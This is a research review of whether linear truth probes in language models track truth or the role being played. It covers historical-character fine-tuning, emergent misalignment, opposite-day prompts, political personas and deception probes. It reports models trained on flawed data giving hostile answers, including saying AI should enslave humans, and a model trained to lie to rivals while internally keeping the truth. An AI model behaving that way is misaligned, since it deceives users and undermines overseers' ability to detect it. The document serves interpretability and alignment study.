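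Sturgeon and colleagues wrote a constitution for each historical character. They also kept the character's system prompt when they tested the fine-tuned and character-trained models.

### Bad medical advice and broader harm

For comparison, they studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in many unrelated situations. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws without warning of them. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to 20% of the test questions unrelated to code, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. The original model never gave such answers. The effect did not appear when users in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code. Betley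 and colleagues suggest that the assistant's apparent intent matters as well as the code it writes.

The misaligned version of Llama, trained on bad medical advice, gave misaligned answers to 6% of open-ended questions. The researchers tested its beliefs on 13 categories of statement unrelated to Darwin's era. Some statements were denials of well-documented atrocities or praise for the leaders responsible, while others were harmless errors, such as naming Paris as the capital of Germany.

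### Challenging a claim and reasoning from it

The researchers also tested whether the models acted as if the claims were true. They adapted two tests from *Believe It or Not*, in which Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false facts in models, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F.

In the challenge test, the user objects that many experts disagree with a claim presented as the character's own, and a judging model decides whether the character still defends it. One fine-tuned Darwin withdrew his claim about the aether while staying in character, answering that he was "no physicist" and should not have spoken with such certainty.

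The questions in the downstream-reasoning test don't mention the claim, but the answers should depend on whether the model accepts it. For example, a model that accepts the higher oven temperature should give different advice about safety in a commercial bakery.

The network's modern information seems to have affected which claims Darwin withdrew. The fine-tuned characters defended 64.9% of the true statements that their era accepted, 14.2% of the falsehoods that their era accepted, and 0.5% of the falsehoods that the person being played would have rejected. Darwin's prompt describes him as modest and willing to admit uncertainty, which could explain why he withdrew claims. But modesty alone would not explain the difference between accepted truths and accepted falsehoods, because a person from 1882 would have had little reason to give up the aether more readily than other accepted ideas.

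An observer could use this difference to judge a claim of unknown accuracy. Suppose the claim is equally likely to be a truth or a falsehood that the era accepted. If a fine-tuned character defends it, the likelihood ratio is 64.9/14.2, or about 4.6, which raises the probability that the claim is true from 50% to 82%.

### How far the readings moved

The challenge test is much less useful for the other two kinds of training, as these results for Llama suggest:

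| Training | Lift of false statements | Defends the falsehood | Reasons from the falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After character training, the models defended 62.3% of their era's falsehoods. Even if they defended every truth, a defence would favour the claim being true by a likelihood ratio of only 1.6. The misaligned model defended 56% of false statements and 35% of true ones, so its defence of a claim is slight evidence that the claim is false.

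Fine-tuning made the characters convincing, but it moved the readings for their false beliefs only 5% of the way from false to true. Characters created with only a prompt or examples defended those beliefs less often than the fine-tuned ones did.

The 0.124 for character training and the 0.05 are slightly different measures, so their ratio doesn't show how much more character training changed the readings. The 0.124 appears to be the lift for falsehoods the person would have believed minus the lift for those the person would have rejected, and it comes from layer 30. At layer 56, this difference was 0.201 for character training and −0.029 for fine-tuning. Character training still changed the readings more.

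The 0.28 figure for emergent misalignment is an average over only the two categories that rose most, denial of atrocities and praise for leaders who committed them. The average over all 13 categories is about 0.11, and harmless factual errors rose by only 0.01. The 56% and 82% figures, however, cover all 13 categories. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also describes the effect as broad but uneven across questions.

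The historical characters and the misaligned model had different amounts of training, which might have explained the contrast. To check, Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned one character, Ada Lovelace, with the same recipe as a misaligned model and the same number of examples, about 7,000. The lift was 0.17 for Lovelace's false beliefs and 0.44 for the atrocity statements. Lovelace defended 3.3% of her false claims, and the misaligned model defended 45.8%.

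The amount of training therefore doesn't explain the difference in behaviour, at least for this character. A sizeable lift also doesn't always make a model defend a claim. Lovelace's lift of 0.17 is more than three times the usual figure for fine-tuned characters, yet she almost always backed down.

### The protection gap

Sturgeon and colleagues also report much larger numbers for what they call the protection gap. It is 0.93 for fine-tuning, 0.86 for the system prompt, 0.56 for character training and 0.46 for 32 biographical examples. The 0.93 figure does not mean that fine-tuning moved the false beliefs 93% of the way to true.

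The protection gap uses raw scores, which usually fall for every kind of statement when the model takes on a character. It measures how much less they fall for falsehoods that the character would have believed:

protection gap = change for believed falsehoods − change for rejected falsehoods

The invented scores below show how the gap can be large when the lift is small.

| Statements | Raw score before | Raw score after | Change |
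|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary false statements | −4.0 | −5.0 | −1.0 |
| Ordinary true statements | 4.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| Falsehoods Darwin would have believed | −0.8 | −1.4 | −0.6 |
| Falsehoods Darwin would have rejected | −1.0 | −2.3 | −1.3 |

The protection gap is −0.6 − (−1.3) = 0.7. On the calibrated scale, the believed falsehoods rise from (−0.8 + 4)/8 = 0.40 to (−1.4 + 5)/8 = 0.45, a lift of 0.05. They rise even though their raw score fell, because the scores used to set the scale fell more.

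The protection gap is a poor measure of how deeply a model has adopted a character's beliefs. In the real data, fine-tuning has a larger gap than character training, although character training has a larger effect on the calibrated scale and on behaviour. The gap at layer 30 was also 0.88 with both 10 and 32 biographical examples, although Llama took on the right identity twice as often with 32.

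Much of the gap may not depend on the particular person either. When the researchers gave Llama facts about the other characters' lives instead, the gap was still 0.67, and it was 0.33 with unrelated encyclopedia facts. The smaller Qwen 3 8B showed a positive gap only with the right person's facts.

Under a system prompt, the raw scores for modern truths fell by 1.73, compared with 1.61 for truths the era accepted and 2.38 for simple timeless facts. There is no sign that the network marks modern discoveries such as DNA as false when the character claims not to know them, although these scores come from the less reliable layer.

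Character training may have a larger effect. The trained models denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. Probe readings for truths the era rejected also fell by 0.146 relative to readings for truths it accepted. But this drop appeared with probes trained on the new models and not with the original probe, so it is weaker evidence than the change in behaviour.

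### Whether the readings predict a defence

If the probe detects something like belief, characters should be more likely to defend false claims that score higher. Sturgeon and colleagues tested this with 1,800 statements and the fine-tuned characters. The correlation between a statement's score and whether the character defended it averaged 0.21 and was positive for 14 of the 15 characters. Characters defended about 7% of statements scoring one standard deviation below average and about 27% of those scoring one standard deviation above.

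The link is real but modest. With a correlation of 0.21, the score accounts for about 4% of the variation in whether a character defends a claim.

A statement's plausibility could raise both its score and the chance that the model defends it. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using how much fine-tuning had changed each score, and the correlation fell only to 0.15. Plausibility is unlikely to be the whole explanation, but both analyses used layer 30. For the misaligned model, the correlation within categories was close to zero (−0.05), so the probe could not predict which claims within a category that model would defend.

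### A new worldview or another character

Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that role-play selects a character the network already contains, while emergent misalignment partly reshapes the network's view of the world. They point out that the truth direction turned much further under emergent misalignment. The cosine similarity between the original and new truth directions was 0.58 for the misaligned Llama and about 0.97 for fine-tuned characters, where 1 means the directions are the same and 0 means they are at right angles.

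However, the 0.58 was measured at layer 56 and the 0.97 at layer 30. At layer 56, the similarity was 0.82 for fine-tuned characters and 0.40 for character training. Character training therefore turned the direction further than emergent misalignment did, so the turn is not specific to emergent misalignment.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) took a related direction, one for honesty, from an ordinary Llama 3.3 70B and applied it to a misaligned version trained on risky financial advice. This raised the misaligned model's honesty score from 46.2% to 79.4%, above the ordinary model's 56.3%. The paper concludes that emergent misalignment had not rotated the honesty direction. Honesty and truth may have different directions, but the misaligned model had not lost the distinction between honest and dishonest answers.

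Emergent misalignment may occur because a model adopts a character. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to find what had changed inside misaligned versions of GPT-4o. One component, which they call a "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. Some misaligned reasoning models also mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

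The misaligned Llama's behaviour fits this explanation. It often defended harmless factual errors too, although the probe readings for those errors had barely changed. A character who gives bad answers and stands by them would do the same, even if the network had not come to treat a false claim, such as Paris being in Germany, as true.

Wang and colleagues also found that a few hundred harmless training examples restored good behaviour. Those examples could hardly have retaught a model twentieth-century history, so the correct information had probably stayed in the weights. This is an inference, because the researchers measured misaligned answers rather than factual accuracy.

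A trained belief can also depend on which character is speaking. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes a model trained on documents stating that Qwen3 believes a false claim. The model acted as if it believed the claim only when the system prompt identified it as Qwen3. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that current measures cannot distinguish a model that believes something from one playing a character who believes it.

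There is good evidence that light role-play leaves the truth representation mostly intact in these models, because the results of the probes and both behavioural tests agree. Character training and emergent misalignment clearly change more, but neither result shows that the network has lost the correct information, since a model that defends a falsehood and reasons from it may still encode the truth.

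### What else the probe may be reading

Sturgeon and colleagues share the worry that the probe tracks more than truth, and some of the figures support it. Fine-tuning raised the average score of the characters' false beliefs by only 0.05, from about 0.38 to 0.43, so even before fine-tuning they scored far above an ordinary falsehood, which scores 0. Claims such as the one about the aether were once respectable and appear in many serious books, so the probe may partly be responding to their plausibility.

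The truth direction does not seem to measure what the character would say. A separate probe distinguished the two kinds of falsehood with 95.2% accuracy, but its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction. The network therefore seems to have separate representations of what is true and what people of an era believed. Like the tests on Alice and Bob, this check can't distinguish truth from what well-informed people believe today.

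The result for character training also depends on how the researchers calibrate the probe. At layer 56, the difference between the two kinds of falsehood was 0.201 with a retrained probe and 0.04 with the original one. It was 0.39 when they kept the original direction but reset the values for true and false on the new model. All three differences are positive, but they vary so much that the size of the change is very uncertain.

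The result also depends on the kind of prompt. Slocum and colleagues tested prompts designed to convince the same Llama model of a false fact rather than to give it a character. Their probe usually classified the false fact as true, although the model often abandoned it when challenged.

Finally, the historical characters ran on only two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B. Qwen showed a similar pattern, defending 17.3% of the era's falsehoods after fine-tuning and 41.6% after character training. Other models may respond differently. *Personascope*, by Berczi, Kim and colleagues, scored how firmly models kept up characters such as Voldemort and Stalin, for example when users asked them to step out of the role. With a system prompt, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.96 out of 1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.35. GPT-4.1 held the identity at least as firmly with a two-sentence prompt as with fine-tuning,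 so a character's refusal to step out of the role is a poor guide to how much the model was trained to play it.

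## Internal truth readings that change with the role

Prompting Llama 3.3 70B to speak as Darwin barely changed its internal truth readings, but other prompts and conversations have reversed such readings, sometimes within two or three exchanges.

### Opposite day

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a truth direction for Google's Gemma 3 27B on general yes-or-no questions, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" They supplied each answer in turn as if the assistant had given it, recorded the activations at the word "Yes" or "No", and trained a linear probe on them to separate the factual answers from the others.

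The researchers then told Gemma that it was opposite day and to answer every question with the opposite of the real answer. They added two sample answers, including one that said the Earth is about a million times larger than the Sun. With this text in the prompt, Gemma answered 11.8% of general questions correctly, compared with 99.0% in an empty chat. A model has to know most of the answers to get 88% of evenly balanced yes-or-no questions wrong. The instruction alone brought the probe's scores for true and false answers much closer together, and after the samples, the false answers scored as more factual than the true ones. A direction for ethics reversed in the same way, and both reversals also appeared in Alibaba's Qwen3 14B.

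One explanation is that the probe had measured which answer the assistant was supposed to give, rather than which answer was true. An assistant in an ordinary chat is supposed to be truthful, so the two were the same for every training question. Lampinen and colleagues therefore refitted the probe on questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, labelling the answers by the facts in both cases. A probe that tracked the required answer would now get about half of its training examples wrong. They used the refitted direction for their main experiments on conversations.

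They summarised the readings with a margin score:

margin = sum over questions of (score of the factual answer − score of the non-factual answer)

The invented scores below are for the question about sound, where "No" is the factual answer.

| Situation | Score of "No" | Score of "Yes" | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty chat | 3.0 | −2.5 | 5.5 |
| A prompt that lowers every score by 2 | 1.0 | −4.5 | 5.5 |
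| A role that reverses the reading | −1.0 | 2.0 | −3.0 |

A shift that affects both answers equally cancels out, so a negative margin means the probe ranks the false answer above the true one.

### Conversations that reverse the readings

Lampinen and colleagues replayed two conversations to Gemma as if it had written the assistant's side. In one, taken from earlier research, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The table shows how often Gemma then answered questions correctly.

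| Questions | Empty chat | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The refitted probe's margin also stayed roughly stable for general facts but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic. This happened in nearly all layers where the probe could detect factuality. The readings changed in much the same way when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation.

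Two further experiments suggest that the role matters more than the subject. In a scripted debate between two copies of a language model about whether they are conscious, the readings swung back and forth as Gemma took each side. Explicit fiction changed the readings far less than the conversations did. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the Sun had hardly any effect, and a story in which a language model named Gemma becomes conscious had a somewhat larger one.

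Lampinen and colleagues partly undid the reversal by adding one exchange to the chakras conversation, in which the user reveals that it was an evaluation and the assistant criticises its earlier replies. The readings moved a good part of the way back towards the facts, but the margin stayed below zero.

Some of the change may come from the word "you". The consciousness questions included "Do you experience qualia?", and the right answer depends on who is answering. A character who was a conscious machine could truthfully say yes. Sturgeon and colleagues avoided this problem in their historical study because their statements never used the first person and made sense without context.

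### One line of politics

In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) tested impersonal claims, so the word "you" can't explain their results. They set each persona with one line, "Respond as an American liberal Democrat" or "Respond as an American conservative Republican", and applied truth probes that they had trained with no persona.

The training statements came from Wikipedia articles on uncontroversial subjects. For example, one true statement was that *2001: A Space Odyssey* is a science fiction film, and the false version was that it is a romantic comedy. The researchers built three kinds of probe for Llama 3.1 8B. One used all the activations of a layer, another used eight components of a sparse autoencoder, and the third used the model's own representations of words such as "true" and "mistaken". With no persona, the probes correctly classified 94 to 99% of new ordinary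 statements. Accuracy stayed high under both personas, except that the sparse autoencoder probe fell from 97% to 88% under the conservative one.

The same probes then rated 360 claims on 12 contested topics, including election integrity, climate change and the COVID-19 pandemic. For claims that liberals tend to endorse, the first probe's median probability of "true" was 86% with no persona and 98% with the liberal persona. With the conservative persona, the medians for all three probes fell well below 50%. Claims that conservatives tend to endorse scored much higher under the conservative persona than under the liberal one.

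The readings of morality probes shifted even more. For contested actions that conservatives tend to approve of, the median probability of "acceptable" ranged from 3 to 21% across probes under the liberal persona and from 67 to 97% under the conservative one.

Kozlowski and colleagues had a language model sort the claims by which side would endorse them, not by whether they were true. The experiment therefore shows that the readings depend on the persona, but not which persona's readings are more accurate. The slant also appeared, with some variation, in seven other models with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

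### The cue to answer

A probe can also fail without any persona. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) compared two ways of presenting a statement to four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. One was the bare sentence "The city of Paris is in France." The other put "Is the following correct?" before it and "Answer:" after it.

For simple facts, the truth direction fitted on bare sentences was almost at right angles to the one fitted on the question format. In some layers, probes trained on bare sentences did much worse on the same facts in the question format. However, directions fitted under differently worded instructions were closely aligned.

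Control prompts suggest that the cue to answer causes much of this change. When Poulis and colleagues kept the opening question but removed "Answer", the truth direction stayed close to the one for bare sentences. When they kept "Answer:" but replaced the question with the nonsense phrase "Green table running bright", the direction still changed substantially in most layers, though less than with the real question. The network may represent truth differently when it is about to reply to a statement than when it has just read one.

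Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) found in *Truth-value judgment in language models* that preceding sentences often changed a truth probe's output even when they had no bearing on whether the statement was true.

### Why Darwin's readings hardly moved

The studies used different models, roles and claims, and read the activations at different points. A further study, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026), helps with the comparison because it used the same model as the Darwin experiment, Llama 3.3 70B. It told the model to "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world", and probes trained on ordinary true and false statements then performed close to chance.

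| Study | Model | What set the role | Where the probe read | Truth readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sturgeon and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | A detailed description of a historical character | The end of a statement in the user's turn | Changed little |
| Lampinen and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | A conversation | The assistant's "Yes" or "No" | Reversed on the topic, stable elsewhere |
| Kozlowski and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | One line | The last token before the reply | Slanted on contested claims, mostly stable elsewhere |
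| Ying and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | One line | An average over the assistant's statement | Close to chance |

Model size does not explain the difference. Lampinen and colleagues found little change in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, a clear reversal at 12 billion and the strongest reversal at 27 billion. The 70-billion-parameter Llama is larger still, but it was stable as Darwin and unstable as a dishonest person, so the role or the method must matter.

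Conversation length doesn't explain these changes in the readings either. A single line was enough to change them in Kozlowski and colleagues' experiments, while long stories had little effect on Gemma's readings. Within the debate, the readings changed from one message to the next.

Whether a role changes a reading probably depends on how settled the claim is. In both Gemma and Llama 3.1 8B, readings on ordinary facts stayed stable while readings on disputed or unusual subjects moved. Part of this difference could come from how probe scores convert to probabilities. A contested claim with a probability of 86% has a probe score of about 1.8, so lowering the score by slightly more than that takes the probability below 50%. Raising the score of an ordinary falsehood by 1.8 would take its probability from 0.2% to only 1.2%. A role could therefore shift both scores by the same amount and reverse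 only the contested reading. Darwin's false beliefs concern questions that are settled today, which may have helped keep their readings stable.

One exception is opposite day, which reversed readings on basic science. Another is climate change, which is politically contested although the science is clear. Kozlowski and colleagues also left political subjects out of their ordinary statements, so the comparison mixes whether a claim is contested with whether it is relevant to the role. Their personas had opinions about the contested claims and probably none about Stanley Kubrick's films. Relevance can't be enough by itself, since half of Darwin's statements concerned his own field. A better test would include settled political facts, such as who won an election decades ago.

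In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) measured how far added text turned the direction of the difference between a model's activations for true and false answers. Text that contradicted what the model had learned turned it further than text that agreed. In three of four models, the angle grew again in later layers for contradictory text and for political fact-checks. The experiment added evidence about a claim rather than a role, so it can only indirectly suggest why truth readings for contested claims might be less stable.

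The other likely cause is where the probe reads. Sturgeon and colleagues read the end of a statement that the user had made, before any cue to answer, whereas Kozlowski and colleagues read the point where the network was about to reply. Poulis and colleagues showed with control prompts that this difference can change the truth direction, at least in small models without personas. Kozlowski and colleagues also found that the personas differed about half as much in how concepts related to each other when they averaged activations over the whole message instead of using its last token.

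However, Darwin's readings changed little when Sturgeon and colleagues put the statements in the assistant's turn, so the speaker's identity alone doesn't explain the difference. Their statements were still complete sentences, not answers to a question. None of these studies read a historical character's activations at the "Yes" in reply to "Does the aether transmit light?", so it is still a conjecture that the reading position explains the conflict.

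### A changed view or the right thing to say

A reversed reading might mean that the network now treats the claim differently, or that the probe measures what the current speaker ought to say, which usually matches the truth. In either case, the weights still encode the knowledge.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how a probe can end up measuring the second thing. In a simple game, the prompt states that an access flag is set to 0 or 1, and a user asks for its value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. Jayabahu rewarded Gemma 2 9B for doing so until it gave the false answer to every rival.

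In the final layer, a probe trained only on conversations with allies scored an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, which means it put almost every pair of examples in the wrong order. As with the probes trained only on Alice's prompts, nothing in the training data separated the true value from the required answer. With rivals the two are always opposite, so a probe's AUROCs for them add up to 1, and this probe scored 0.994 for predicting the required answer.

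Jayabahu trained a second probe on both kinds of conversation, and it scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the network still carried the true value while it lied. The second probe had about twice as many training examples as the first, which may account for some of the improvement, and it may have been reading a copy of the number in the prompt. In another version, the model had to work out the value by comparing two quantities. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation again reached 1.000, but only in deeper layers, and the models in that version did not lie reliably.

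The results from conversations and political personas also fit the idea that a probe tracks the right thing to say. After both conversations, the probe readings reversed on questions about the topic, which Gemma mostly answered wrongly, but held on general questions, 95% of which it still answered correctly. Llama's conservative persona rarely denied climate change, and the probes rated many conservative claims as untrue even under that persona. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a deception probe flagged a truthful reply from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson whose job was to protect the company's reputation. The probe also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

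The readings reversed even after the opposite-day refit, which was meant to rule this out. That counts against the simplest version of the idea, but the refit covered only one kind of falsehood. A speaker who reverses every answer on instruction differs from one who earnestly claims to be conscious. The refitted probe might have stopped tracking what the first speaker says while still tracking what the second says, much as some probes tracked Alice's opinions in the earlier experiments.

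Evidence also suggests that the network itself works differently in a role. Kozlowski and colleagues pushed Llama's activations along one scale, such as soft to hard, and measured how this changed its ratings of words on another, such as good to bad. They could predict the changes from how closely the two scales aligned under each persona. The changes under the conservative persona had a correlation of 0.74 with that persona's own alignments and 0.57 with the liberal persona's. A persona therefore changes relations between concepts that affect the model's answers, so the slant is probably not just a fault in the probes.

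Lampinen and colleagues favour role-play over a change of belief. The swings during the debate support them, because someone persuaded by an argument would not normally change sides with every message. The most likely account combines both explanations. While the network writes as a character, it uses that character's associations, and a probe near the answer picks them up. How much each explanation contributes is unknown.

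A probe can also be trained to follow either the role or the facts, depending on the training labels, as with Alice and Bob. Ying and colleagues labeled true statements from their "dishonest person" as lies, because the user had asked for false ones. A probe trained on all their datasets together also did well on the "dishonest person" dataset, which it could do only by rating the false statements as honest. Jayabahu's second probe followed the facts instead.

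This also limits what we can conclude from an earlier result that seems to show models still represent the truth when they lie. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, told models to be honest or dishonest and found that probes could predict the resulting "True" or "False" in both cases. They suggest that the model keeps the factual signal and switches its answer late. But they trained the probes to predict the model's answer, so the probes' success is equally compatible with a network that represents only the answer it is about to give.

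### Checking a reading taken in a role

Before using a truth probe's reading from a character, a researcher can calibrate the probe in that role by scoring statements known to be true or false under the same prompt, in the same turn and at the same word as the claim in question. The set should include truths and falsehoods the character would assert, and truths and falsehoods it would deny. If it includes only truths the character accepts and falsehoods it rejects, the researcher can't tell whether the probe is tracking truth or what the character would say.

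Reporting the original probe alongside a refitted one is safer than reporting either alone. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B 14 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. Probes refitted for each wording, using only conversations with allies, scored between 0.080 and 1.000 on rivals, while a single fixed probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000. For one wording, both probes were perfect on allies, but on rivals the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe 0.986. But another fixed probe, which Jayabahu trained on values stated in the prompt, fell to 0.282 when the model had to infer the value, while a refitted probe reached 1.000.

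Unrelated facts make useful controls. If readings on basic science reverse along with the claim in question, as they did on opposite day, something has affected the probe in general. If they stay stable, the change is specific to some claims, but the probe may still be wrong about those. Gemma's readings on general facts stayed stable even though its readings on chakras reversed.

Suppose a probe is right about 95% of control facts, and it rates as true a claim that the character would assert. If the probe tracks the truth, the likelihood ratio for this reading is 0.95/0.05, or 19. If it tracks the role, the reading has a probability of 0.95 whether or not the claim is true, so the ratio is 1. An observer who considers these two possibilities equally likely should average the probabilities of the reading across them, first for a true claim and then for a false one, which gives a ratio of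 0.95/0.50, or 1.9. Starting from even odds, the reading then raises the probability that the claim is true to about 66%, compared with 95% if the probe were known to track the truth.

The observer should also ask the same network about the claim outside the role, in a new chat. In an empty chat, Gemma answered 77.8% of the chakra questions correctly, which means it knew about 56% of the answers if it guessed between yes and no on the rest. After the role-play it got every question wrong, although random guessing would have got about half right. Getting them all wrong required the network to distinguish the two answers each time, but it may have needed to know only which one a believer in chakras would give.
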